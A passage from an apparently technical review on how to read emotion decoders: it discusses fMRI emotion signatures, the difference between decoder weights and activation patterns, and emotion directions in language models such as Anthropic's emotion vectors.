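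In the group's current trial, the researchers look for a signal in each patient that follows her symptoms and that stimulation "normalizes". They therefore choose a signal that stimulation affects, but that signal may not be part of how stimulation improves mood. According to the review *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* (2025), the last stage is a blinded comparison in which each patient receives stimulation triggered by her own signal and, at other times, stimulation on a fixed schedule. This will show whether the signal is useful for timing the treatment, which it could be without causing depression.

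A larger study has the same gap between effect and cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, implanted electrodes in 26 patients with severe depression. The stimulation was not closed-loop, and half of the patients responded in a phase when everyone knew they were receiving it. The researchers also recorded from the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a structure closely linked to the amygdala. Theta activity there, a slow rhythm, was stronger on days when patients were more depressed, with a correlation of 0.42.

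Patients then received two weeks of real and two weeks of sham stimulation in random order. In the nine patients with suitable recordings, real stimulation lowered theta activity more than sham did. Because the order was random, this is good evidence that stimulation affects theta activity. However, the link between theta activity and how depressed patients felt is only a correlation. The two findings do not show that stimulation relieves depression *by* lowering theta activity, since it could have each effect independently.

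The newest closed-loop result comes from a team at Zhejiang University in China, which presented a system called DeepAxtiv in November 2026. The system selects a site for each patient, estimates symptoms from brain activity and adjusts the stimulation to match. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) reports that all six patients improved and five reached remission, within one to eight weeks, but the study had no control group. When the team switched off one patient's stimulation, her symptoms changed markedly, and they eased when it was switched back on. Inside BCI calls this the strongest evidence so far, although the team reported no blinding. It is evidence that stimulation affects her symptoms, but it does not test whether the brain activity used to estimate those symptoms is one of their causes.

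## How have brain-imaging studies of emotion read their decoders?

Neuroscientists often publish an emotion decoder as a *signature*, a map with one weight per voxel. Other researchers can apply it to new scans to estimate how strongly a person feels the emotion, and they need only the weights to do this. But the researchers who build signatures usually also show the weights on an image of the brain and discuss what the highlighted regions contribute to the emotion.

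### A signature of negative emotion

Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, scanned 182 people who looked at 15 unpleasant photographs, mostly of injury and illness, and 15 neutral ones, mostly of objects. After each photograph, the viewers rated how negative they felt on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated one brain map for each rating level a person used, up to five per person. They trained the decoder on 121 people and kept the other 61 for testing.

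The researchers had more than 300,000 voxels, so they first combined voxels that varied together into components. They then used a lasso to select the components that predicted the ratings, and converted the result back into a weight for each voxel. They called the decoder PINES, for picture-induced negative emotion signature.

In the test group, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.92 with each person's ratings. This correlation uses at most five maps per person, each an average over many photographs. When Chang and colleagues tested each person in the training group with a decoder trained on the others, the correlation for single photographs was 0.66.

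The label is the viewer's own rating, so the design is response-based and the regions that express the emotion are only candidate causes. The photographs could also explain part of the accuracy, since anything the brain does differently for an injury than for a household object helps the decoder. Chang and colleagues checked this by looking at the unpleasant photographs alone, where the signature's average response to a photograph still had a correlation of 0.67 with the photograph's average rating. They also trained a decoder without the occipital lobe, which contains much of the visual cortex, and it reached 0.89 in the test group. These results make a purely visual explanation unlikely. General alertness is also unlikely to explain the accuracy, because the signature could not reliably distinguish strong from weak pain in 28 other people.

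The published map shows the voxels whose weights passed a statistical test. Chang and colleagues found positive weights in the amygdala, the insula and several other regions, and wrote that a positive weight means "greater activity predicts more negative emotion". This is true only if the activity of all other voxels stays the same. In the earlier example with four clips, voxel A had a negative weight even though its activity rose with fear.

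### What a bootstrap test shows

The test was a *bootstrap*, which measures how much a weight depends on the particular data used to train the decoder. Chang and colleagues sampled their training data at random with replacement, so some items appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 5,000 times, retraining the decoder on each sample. A voxel passed if its weights across the retrained decoders were large on average compared with their standard deviation.

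At a threshold of p < 0.001, 5,303 of the 328,796 voxels passed, or 1.6 percent. About 329 would pass by chance even if no voxel had a consistent weight, so chance could explain only about 6 percent of the voxels on the map.

The test shows that a weight is stable, but a suppressor's weight can be stable too. In the heartbeat example, the second electrode gets a weight of −1 in any sample of clips, so the standard deviation is zero and no threshold would remove the electrode from the map. The false weights in the simulation by Haufe and colleagues were stable for the same reason.

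Voxels that carry the signal can fail the test. Suppose two voxels both record exactly the fear signal, and a lasso decoder picks one of them at random in each sample. Each voxel's weight is 1 in half of the samples and 0 in the other half, so its mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 and its z-value is 1. A threshold of p < 0.001 requires a z-value of about 3.3, so the map would omit both voxels but keep the suppressor. PINES is less prone to this problem because its components give similar weights to voxels that vary together.

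Even if some weights are stable, the map as a whole may look different in another sample. Tian and Zalesky, and Chen and colleagues, found that raw weights agreed poorly in studies of differences between people, but the weights of emotion decoders can vary widely too. Chang and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each participant, and the weight maps had an average correlation of only 0.11 with PINES. These decoders still predicted ratings of single photographs with an average correlation of 0.54. Very different weight maps can thus predict the same feeling fairly well. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* lists variation from run to run as one reason why it is a mistake to infer the important brain regions from a trained classifier.

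Some researchers rank whole regions by their weights instead of testing single voxels. In *Decoding negative affect personality trait from patterns of brain activation*, Fernandes, Portugal and colleagues (2017) predicted how prone 34 volunteers were to negative moods from their brain responses to pictures of people with guns. They used multiple kernel learning, one of the two methods that Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda later tested in simulations. It gave nonzero weights to 37 of 116 regions, and its predictions correlated at 0.52 with the volunteers' questionnaire scores. Fernandes and colleagues correctly interpreted the ranking as each region's contribution to the prediction, but they also related some of the regions to perception and others to emotional evaluation. This second interpretation assumes that a region has its weight because of its usual function and not because it acts as a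 suppressor.

### Deleting regions from a decoder

Chang and colleagues grouped the largest regions on their thresholded map into nine networks of regions whose responses rose and fell together. In "virtual lesions", they deleted one network's weights and measured how well the rest of the signature still predicted the ratings. They also tested each network alone. The table shows five of the nine networks. Accuracy is for telling the highest rating from the lowest, where chance is 50 percent, and r is the average correlation with the ratings. The complete thresholded signature had an accuracy of 91.5 percent and an r of 0.89.

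| Network | Accuracy alone | r alone | Accuracy without it | r without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual (lateral occipital) | 83.0% | 0.73 | 85.1% | 0.72 |
| Sensorimotor and cerebellum | 78.7% | 0.72 | 91.5% | 0.84 |
| Amygdala and insula | 59.6% | 0.39 | 91.5% | 0.90 |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 51.1% | −0.05 | 85.1% | 0.83 |
| Precuneus and caudate | 48.9% | −0.15 | 89.4% | 0.85 |

The parahippocampal network alone predicted no better than chance, yet deleting it lowered accuracy as much as deleting the visual network, which predicted well alone. A group of suppressors would produce this result. When the parahippocampal gyrus's activity was multiplied by its weights and summed, the correlation with the ratings was close to zero. If the gyrus became less active as people felt worse, as its negative weights in PINES might suggest, that sum would rise with the ratings. The evidence is not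 conclusive, because the loss of accuracy was not statistically significant with 47 test participants, and voxels with opposite responses could cancel each other within the network. Calculating a pattern for these voxels would help to settle the question.

Chang and colleagues conclude that no single network was necessary or sufficient for predicting negative emotion, and the table supports this. They also take the result as support for theories in which emotions arise from the interaction of many brain systems, but that conclusion needs more evidence. A virtual lesion only removes numbers from the decoder's sum, after the viewer's intact brain has already produced the feeling. Deleting the amygdala and the insula did not lower the accuracy, but the remaining voxels may carry the same signal. To find out whether a region is necessary for the feeling, an experimenter has to change that region's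 activity, as Katz and colleagues did in monkeys.

### Weights and patterns for felt fear

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) examined both weights and patterns in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*. They showed 67 people 80 photographs of animals, people and scenes and asked them to rate their fear after each one. The decoder was a support vector regression, a version of the support vector machine that predicts a number instead of a class. In 20 new people, its predictions correlated with each person's ratings at an average of 0.87 across five maps and 0.40 across single photographs.

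Zhou and colleagues warn that a voxel with a large weight may help the decoder control for noise and have no direct relation to fear. They therefore used the Haufe transformation to turn the weights into an activation pattern, tested both the weights and the pattern with 10,000 bootstrap samples, and showed the two maps side by side with their overlap. The bootstrap test is more informative for the pattern, because a stable pattern entry means that the voxel's activity reliably varies with the decoder's output.

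When Zhou and colleagues fitted a decoder to each person separately, nearly all regions with consistent weights also had consistent pattern entries. Suppressors therefore did not dominate the map of regions in this study. The signs still need checking, because voxel A in the four-clip example would count as overlap despite its negative weight and positive pattern entry. Zhou and colleagues also found the patterns "remarkably similar" to a map made by testing each voxel separately. The transformation tends to reproduce such a map anyway, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

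The study's main conclusion is that the brain represents felt fear in many regions rather than in a single "fear center". One argument is that a decoder restricted to the amygdala did much worse than the whole-brain decoder, with a correlation of 0.25 compared with 0.59 across all ratings of the 20 new people. About 10,000 voxels chosen at random from the entire brain were enough for the best performance, while voxels from any single network did worse.

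Higher accuracy from more regions is weak evidence that those regions carry the emotion signal. Other regions could help a whole-brain decoder by removing noise from the amygdala's signal, as the second electrode does for the first in the heartbeat example. Zhou and colleagues have better evidence that activity in many regions varies with fear. Their searchlights predicted fear from small regions in many parts of the brain, and the pattern entries were also widespread.

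Decoder weights don't show which brain regions produce the feeling of fear. Zhou and colleagues write that this feeling "requires engagement of distributed brain systems", which is a claim about causes. Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that fMRI without direct manipulation of the brain cannot show whether the amygdala plays a causal role. They discuss patients who have lost the amygdala on both sides. One never reported more than minimal fear, but patients with this damage have panicked after breathing air with added carbon dioxide.

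### Raw and transformed weights in the amygdala

Zhou and colleagues found similar regions in both maps, but the choice of map mattered more in a newer study. In *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions*, Bo, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked whether some parts of the amygdala respond more to pleasant things and others more to unpleasant ones, as single-neuron recordings in animals suggest. Twenty people viewed 60 pleasant, neutral and unpleasant photographs five times each. A lasso decoder used the viewers' amygdala voxels to predict other people's pleasantness ratings of each photograph. This design is stimulus-based because the labels describe the photographs.

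In the core of the amygdala, the decoder's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.164. Predictions based only on the average activity of the same voxels correlated at 0.157, which was not significantly different. After the transformation, 98.8 percent of the voxels had a negative entry, meaning they were more active when the decoder predicted an unpleasant photograph. When the researchers included the tissue around the amygdala, 18.9 percent of the voxels had a positive entry.

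Bo and colleagues then used this larger area to test whether the sign of a voxel's raw weight shows which photographs it responds to more. Voxels with positive raw weights showed no significant difference in activity between pleasant and unpleasant photographs (p = 0.26), whereas voxels with positive values in the transformed map were more active during pleasant ones (p = 0.03). In both maps, voxels with negative values were more active during unpleasant photographs. A researcher who coloured voxels by their raw weights would therefore have marked the positive ones as more responsive to pleasant photographs without evidence that they were.

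The comparison somewhat favours the transformed map, because Bo and colleagues calculated the patterns and checked them on the same people. A positive entry in that map already means that the voxel's activity rises with the predicted pleasantness, so some agreement is built in. But the raw weights were also fitted to these people, and they still failed the check.

The decoder's low accuracy is a bigger concern. A correlation of 0.164 means that its output shares less than 3 percent of its variance with the ratings. The rest is noise, and the pattern also shows which voxels vary with that noise. If the amygdala's voxels fluctuate together, most of them will covary with the output in the same direction, whichever kind of photograph they respond to more strongly. The figure of 98.8 percent may therefore exaggerate how uniform the amygdala is. Comparing each voxel's responses to pleasant and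 unpleasant photographs would be a simple check that needs no decoder. Even a uniform result would not rule out a mixture of neurons, because each voxel averages over many of them.

### Comparing the maps of two signatures

Researchers also compare weight maps to find out whether two experiences involve the same brain activity. Chang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.01 between the weights of PINES and those of a signature for physical pain. Zhou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.02 between their fear signature and a signature of conditioned threat, the response to a cue that people have learned predicts an electric shock. Both groups take these low correlations as evidence that the brain represents the two experiences differently.

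Yet two decoders of the same signal can have unrelated weights. Suppose a second recording matches the heartbeat example, except that the heartbeat reaches the second electrode with the opposite sign. The best weights are then 1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. Multiplying the two sets of weights entry by entry and adding the products gives 1 − 1 = 0, so they are unrelated by this measure. The fear signal reaches only the first electrode in both recordings, so the pattern is (1, 0) for both decoders.

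Zhou and colleagues found that the weights of their fear signature had a correlation of only 0.08 with those of PINES. But PINES predicted fear with an average within-person correlation of about 0.6, and the fear signature predicted general negative emotion with a correlation of 0.63. The two decoders respond to much of the same signal despite their different weights.

Zhou and colleagues also applied each signature to the other's data, which gives considerably stronger evidence that the two responses differ. The fear signature distinguished the threat cue from a safe cue with only 57 and 62 percent accuracy in two data sets, neither significantly above chance. The threat signature reached 93 percent in one of these data sets, but its output correlated with fear ratings at only 0.16 to 0.24.

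A decoder can also fail to transfer because the noise differs between data sets. If we apply the first heartbeat decoder to the second recording, where only the noise has changed, its output is the fear signal plus twice the heartbeat, and its correlation with fear drops from 1 to 0.16. Both signatures worked in at least one data set from another laboratory, which makes this explanation less likely. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the studies used different tasks and stimuli, and they recommend repeating the comparison with matched tasks and stimuli.

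This uncertainty also affects claims about individual regions. In *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2020) trained one decoder to predict felt fear and another to predict bodily reactions. The amygdala and insula appeared to matter mainly for bodily reactions, and parts of the prefrontal cortex mainly for felt fear. Zhou and colleagues, however, found the amygdala in their maps of felt fear. The labels also differed, because participants in the earlier study rated before the scan how much they generally feared various animals. The two studies may therefore have decoded somewhat different kinds of fear. A region's importance to a decoder also depends on the noise in each data set.

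### Is a signature the fingerprint of an emotion?

The word "signature" suggests that each emotion has its own characteristic brain activity. In *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct*, Kragel and LaBar (2015) trained decoders on people's responses to films and instrumental music. The decoders distinguished contentment, amusement, surprise, fear, anger, sadness and a neutral state.

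In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, Kragel, Knodt and colleagues (2016) later applied these decoders to people resting in the scanner. When 21 people reported their feelings at random moments, the decoders' classifications matched their reports 27.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.5 percent by chance. Among another 499 people, those with more symptoms of depression had more moments that the decoders classified as sad. Kragel and colleagues conclude that the results support theories in which emotions correspond to "separable neural substrates".

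The decoders can predict feelings outside the experiment they were trained on, though with modest accuracy. But a decoder can distinguish two emotions even if they involve the same parts of the brain. For example, if fear raises the activity of two voxels, and anger raises one and lowers the other, a decoder can tell fear from anger perfectly even though both voxels take part in both emotions.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the idea that an emotion has a fingerprint in the brain. *Pattern classification*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, describes a classifier that she and her collaborators trained on 148 brain maps, each summarizing one study of happiness, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. It assigned 66 percent of the maps to the right emotion. Barrett calls its map for happiness a statistical summary of many different happy maps, not the brain state of happiness.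 The summary may have little or even nothing in common with any one of those maps. She compares the classifier to one that tells photographs of dogs from those of cats, birds, guinea pigs and fish. That classifier summarizes how dogs differ from these animals on average, but it hasn't found the essence of a dog. Barrett also made this argument in an article with Elizabeth Clark-Polner and Timothy Johnson.

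A decoder can be always right even when its weights suggest a pattern that occurs in nobody's brain. Suppose voxels A and B are both at 0 when people are calm, and fear raises only A to 2 in half of all people and only B to 2 in the other half. A decoder that adds the two voxels gives 2 for every frightened person and 0 for every calm one. Its equal weights suggest that fear activates both voxels, but in each person it activates only one. The Haufe transformation does not solve this problem, because it corrects for suppressors but still averages over people, so the resulting pattern also has equal entries for both voxels.

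Researchers who build signatures partly agree with Barrett's objection about what a signature means. Zhou and colleagues call theirs "a statistical summary of a highly variable set of instances" and ask whether it can still predict the fear of individuals. It significantly predicted the ratings of single photographs for 61 of the 67 people in the first group and for 16 of the 20 new people. These results support using the signature for prediction, but they do not answer Barrett's objection, since the decoder in the example with voxels A and B also works for everyone.

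The patterns that Zhou and colleagues calculated separately for each person are more relevant. In many regions, the entries tended to have the same sign across people. People's brain responses during fear of threatening photographs therefore probably have something in common, although some people may differ from the average.

Chang and colleagues also aimed mainly to predict. They wanted a measure that other researchers could test on new people, and they caution that PINES is not necessarily a marker of negative emotion in general. But they also write that accurate and specific signatures are presumably closer to the brain's representations of emotional experience. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the underlying inference the "decoder's dictum", which holds that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity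 represents that information. Barrett's example gives reason to doubt this inference, even when the decoder is accurate.

Researchers on both sides of this disagreement have worked together. Tor Wager, who helped develop both PINES and the fear signature, was lead author on the study behind Barrett's classifier. He and Barrett also worked together on *Representation, pattern information, and brain signatures* (Kragel, Koban and colleagues, 2018), a review of the theory behind such models.

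The choice of stimuli can also make emotions look more distinct than they are. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* points out that researchers typically choose films, pictures or music that they expect to produce common examples of each emotion and separate the categories as well as possible. A decoder trained on such material may be accurate even if the material leaves out less typical cases, such as fear on a roller coaster.

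### Signatures as measuring instruments

A researcher who only wants to measure an emotion can ignore most of these problems and should use the weights, not the pattern. In the heartbeat example, multiplying the electrode readings by the pattern (1, 0) instead of the weights would leave the heartbeat in the result.

*Temporal Interactions between Neural Proxies for Memory Recall, Negative Affect*, a study of people with major depression, multiplied each scan by the PINES weights to estimate how negative the person felt from moment to moment. The main risk is that a signature may not work in a new situation. Chang and colleagues had trained PINES on photographs, and they said that nobody had yet tested it on emotions that people bring on by remembering something.

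Some signatures work better than others on new data. *Affective neural signatures do not distinguish women with emotion dysregulation* combined three studies in which people viewed negative and neutral pictures. PINES responded much more strongly to the negative pictures, by 2.07 standard deviations, and a signature for anger also responded in the expected direction, by 0.81. The signature for sadness responded slightly more to neutral pictures (−0.23). These comparisons do not depend on which regions have large weights, so researchers can evaluate a signature as a measure without interpreting its map.

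Interpreting the map requires further analysis. Hebart and Baker (2017) describe six differences between decoding and the standard voxel-by-voxel analysis, including what counts as signal and noise. They also give four examples of wrong interpretations that result from confusing the two methods. Zhou and colleagues follow earlier statistical work that recommends using both weights and patterns to interpret a decoder.

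## Are emotion directions in language models weights or patterns?

A brain map shows where a decoder's large weights lie, but a language model's activations are a list of numbers without locations. Researchers therefore look for an *emotion direction*, a list of the same length that they take to represent an emotion. Some methods produce a decoder's weights and others produce a pattern, but papers often call both an "emotion vector".

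### Why single coordinates mean little

A voxel is a piece of tissue with a known position, whatever analysis a researcher runs. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no such identity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list has 4,096 numbers, according to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), and later layers read it by multiplying it by tables of learned numbers. If M is such a table, x is the list of activations and R is a rotation, then

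(MRᵀ)(Rx) = Mx

We could therefore rotate all the activations and adjust the tables to match. Every coordinate would hold a different number, but the later layers would receive the same input. So a large entry at coordinate 1,000 of an emotion direction may be an accident of how training arranged the coordinates.

Real models are not perfectly symmetrical in this way. Some coordinates vary much more than others, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) rescaled each coordinate to keep a few from dominating its decoders. The neurons inside a layer are also more distinctive than coordinates of the residual stream, because each neuron applies a non-linear function to its own input. But *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) scored single neurons on how well they distinguished one emotion from the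 others, and concluded that emotional content is spread widely across neurons and layers.

Rotating the activations rotates the weights and the pattern together, so the angle between them stays the same. It is therefore more useful to ask which direction represents the emotion than which coordinates have large entries. Researchers compare directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

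### What each method estimates

A *probe* is a decoder trained on a language model's activations. If it is a logistic regression or a support vector machine, its weights are the emotion direction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* used logistic regression to separate pairs of emotions and found that accuracy rose with depth, then tapered off in the final layers. Accuracy measures how well the probe can tell the emotions apart using the activations, but the weights may point partly away from distractors instead of along the emotion signal.

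A *difference of means* is the average activation with the emotion minus the average without it. Suppose a share p of the texts express fear (t = 1) and the rest do not (t = 0), with average activations μ₊ and μ₋. Then

Cov(x, t) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

Var(t) = p(1 − p)

A pattern is the covariance of the activations with the label, divided by the label's variance, so it equals μ₊ − μ₋, the difference between the two class means. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proves this for image models. The result holds for any share p of positive examples and requires no decoder.

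Other researchers use the first *principal component*, the direction along which a set of data varies most. They often start with contrasting pairs of texts, such as the same scene told fearfully and calmly, and subtract the activation for one text from the activation for the other. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version that then subtracts the average difference before calculating the component.

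This last step can remove the signal. Suppose fear always adds 2 to the first coordinate, and chance adds 1 or −1 to the second. The differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their average, (2, 0), is the pattern. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first component is (0, 1), which is the distractor. To avoid this, one can subtract the calm text from the fearful one in half of the pairs and the fearful text from the calm one in the other half. The average difference is then zero, and the first component is (1, 0). But if chance added 3 or −3 instead, the first component would be (0, 1) again. The first component matches the emotion direction only if the emotion is the largest source of variation. It also need not resemble a decoder's weights, since the calculation does not try to predict the label.

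| Method | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression or support vector machine | Weights |
| Difference of means | Pattern |
| Difference between two clusters found without labels | Pattern of whatever separates the clusters |
| First principal component | Largest variation, possibly neither |

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used all four methods to find a direction for positive and negative sentiment. It also used a fifth, which searches for the direction that most affects the model's output when researchers swap activations along it between texts.

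A principal component can be close to a difference of means if the data are suitable. Reichman and colleagues rewrote neutral sentences in several emotions, so that emotion was the main difference between the texts. *Under Pressure* (2026) calculated directions for seven emotional framings of a prompt, each relative to a calm version. The first principal component of these directions had a cosine similarity of 0.951 with the average of three negative framings minus the average of two positive ones.

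### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues started with the stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written for the 171 emotion words, 12 on each of 100 topics per word. They checked ten stories for each of 30 emotions by hand. The activations, averaged from the fiftieth token onward, usually came from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers then averaged over all stories for an emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. For "afraid", this gives

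v = μ_afraid − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ₁₇₁)/171

The average on the right includes the "afraid" stories. If we separate them out, v is 170/171 times the difference between the "afraid" average and the average of the other 170 emotions. This makes v a difference of means, and therefore a pattern, for the label "afraid rather than another emotion". Anything that all 171 emotions have in common, such as a character having strong feelings, cancels out.

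The subtraction also largely cancels the effect of the topics, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. It does not cancel details that regularly accompany fear in stories, such as darkness. Sofroniew and colleagues think some such confounds probably remain.

They also found that activity along these vectors sometimes changed for reasons unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and calculated the principal components. They kept the top components that together explained 50 percent of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector:

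v′ = v − UUᵀv

Here the columns of U are the neutral components, and UUᵀv is the part of v that lies along them.

### What the removal does to a pattern

The vector remains a pure pattern only if it had no part along the neutral components. If fear shifts activations partly along a direction in which they also vary in neutral text, the vector loses that part of the pattern.

The result has something in common with a decoder's weights. Suppose the noise has principal components u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. We can write the pattern as a sum of parts along them, and linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the pattern by the inverse of the covariance matrix, divides each part by its variance:

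pattern = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …

weights ∝ (c₁/λ₁)u₁ + (c₂/λ₂)u₂ + …

The decoder shrinks the parts of the pattern that lie along noisy directions. Anthropic's procedure sets the noisiest parts to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it is a rough version of the same correction.

In the earlier example with two correlated features, only x₁ carried the fear signal, and the best weights were in the proportion 1 to 2. If neutral texts vary in the same way as the noise in that example, their first component is proportional to (1, −0.31) and explains 95 percent of the variance, so the procedure would remove it.

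| Direction | x₁ | x₂ | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Pattern after the removal | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| Best weights | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |

The second feature carries no fear signal, but after the removal its entry in the new vector is three times as large as the first feature's. The new vector detects fear better but describes less accurately how fear appears in the features. Its cosine is 0.99 with the best weights and 0.30 with the pattern.

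In a real model, the change seems to be much smaller. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated Anthropic's procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B with newly generated stories. There, the removal took out 18 percent of the vectors' variance. A vector that loses 18 percent of its squared length still has a cosine of √0.82 ≈ 0.91 with the original. Anthropic's vectors probably also remain close to patterns, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings hold without the removal. The removal's visible effect was to reduce fluctuations from token to token, as we would expect if it mainly suppresses noise.

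In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested vectors with and without the removal, because the removal might also discard useful signal. They used 7,417 online comments to calculate vectors for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. The removal helped the vectors distinguish emotions in other texts, but it did not consistently help them predict whether a text was positive or negative.

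### Using a pattern as a detector

To measure how strongly an emotion is present in a text, researchers usually multiply each activation by the matching entry of the emotion direction and add up the products. They are then using the direction as weights, even if it is a pattern. Suppose the emotion signal s has the pattern a and a distractor d has the pattern b, so that x = as + bd. The result is

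aᵀx = (aᵀa)s + (aᵀb)d

If the emotion's pattern is used as the weights, the distractor affects the readout unless its pattern is at right angles to the emotion's. In the heartbeat example, the patterns of fear, (1, 0), and of the heartbeat, (1, 1), are not at right angles, so the heartbeat affects the fear readout.

Some distractors may remain even after neutral components are removed. Hollowell searched a large collection of documents for the token on which each emotion vector was most active. For at least 52 percent of the vectors, that token expressed no concept of its own. Even in documents that contained the vector's emotion word, the peak was on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. Some of these peaks may not be errors, however. Hollowell cites earlier research that found language models summarize sentiment at neutral positions such as punctuation and names, so a peak on a comma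 may reflect the emotion of the preceding words.

A trained probe can fail on new texts, because its weights cancel the distractors in its training data and other texts may have different ones. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise which of 15 emotions a speaker in a dialogue felt, including emotions the speaker was hiding. On dialogues held out from training, its accuracy ranged from 39 to 83 percent across five kinds of scenario, with chance at about 7 percent. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of its training data. The probe had a harder task than the story vectors and used different texts, so comparing the two is not a fair test of weights against patterns.

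### How far weights and patterns diverge

Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the difference directly, though for reasoning and not for emotions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks step by step. They copied the activations from each token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled each set of activations by whether the second run's answer was correct.

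They trained logistic regressions with an L2 penalty to predict this label, one for each task at each of three layers in both models, for a total of 150 probes. For each probe, they calculated the weights, the pattern from the Haufe transformation and the difference of means. The table shows median cosines.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
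| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Weights from overlapping training sets | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Patterns from overlapping training sets | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weights and the pattern were about 73 degrees apart in Llama and 77 degrees in Qwen. The probes still worked well on new questions. When one successful and one unsuccessful set of activations are picked at random, the probe scores the successful one higher 84 percent of the time in Llama and 80 percent in Qwen. The probe's output can still change when the pattern is added, even though the cosine between the weights and the pattern is small. With the pattern scaled as in the earlier formula, wᵀa is always 1, so adding the pattern to an activation raises the output by exactly 1.

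The pattern and the difference of means are identical for a least-squares decoder, so their near-perfect match is expected. The stability figures are more informative. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and reported the cosine between the two least similar versions. Any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions, so weights trained on entirely separate questions would probably agree less.

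Distractors could produce the low cosine between weights and patterns, but so could unequal variances. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a probe gives them equal weight after both are rescaled to a variance of 1. In the original units, the weights are (1, 0.1) and the pattern is (1, 10), so their cosine is 0.20 even though there is no distractor to cancel. In the rescaled units, the cosine is 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained their probes on rescaled activations and converted the weights back before comparing them with the patterns, so coordinates with unusually high variance may partly explain the low cosine. Calculating the cosines in rescaled units as well would show how much these coordinates contribute. In either case, the weights are a poor estimate of how the two kinds of activations differ, and Mehrafarin and Konstas used averages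 to build the directions for their own experiments.

### Tests with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of an emotion in a language model. With an image classifier, researchers can add a concept to a picture and measure how the activations change. Pahde and colleagues did this by adding timestamps to photographs of skin, brightening X-rays of hands and changing single body parts of computer-generated birds. They compared the measured change with the weights of a support vector machine and with a pattern.

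The pattern was closer than the weights to the measured change in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, for all three kinds of picture. The weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from those without it. Rescaling the features brought the weights closer to the measured change, but the pattern was still closer. The same group found in a related study, *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), that patterns had cosines above 0.9 with the average change in VGG16, compared with less than 0.6 for weights from four kinds of decoder.

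This test favours patterns, because the "true" direction is itself an average difference between activations with and without the concept. But the researchers calculated the patterns from separate groups of pictures that also differed in other ways, so the result still shows that these other differences largely averaged out.

Pahde and colleagues also tested whether the choice between pattern and weights matters in practice. They retrained networks to stop reacting to changes along the direction of an unwanted feature, such as the timestamp. Before retraining, 62 percent of the importance in VGG16's attribution maps fell on the timestamp. Retraining with the pattern reduced this to 26 percent, but with weights from four kinds of decoder it stayed between 54 and 60 percent. In two other networks, the choice hardly changed the maps but affected accuracy on test photographs that all had a timestamp.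 ResNet18 classified 73 percent of them correctly after retraining with the pattern, compared with 54 to 60 percent with weights. EfficientNet-B0 classified 61 percent correctly with the pattern and 54 to 55 percent with weights.

Pahde and colleagues recommend using weights to decide whether a concept is present and patterns for tasks that need the concept's direction. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* makes a similar distinction in a study of unsafe prompts, using a trained probe as a detector and a difference of means to measure how far the safety direction rotates between a model and its successor.

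### Differences between emotion studies

Most of the emotion studies above use differences of means, but their results can still disagree because they use different texts and subtract different averages. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the first two principal components of their vectors correlated with human ratings of pleasantness (0.81) and intensity (0.66). Hollowell found similar correlations in Gemma (0.72 and 0.67), though the intensity correlation held only in late layers and with all 171 emotions.

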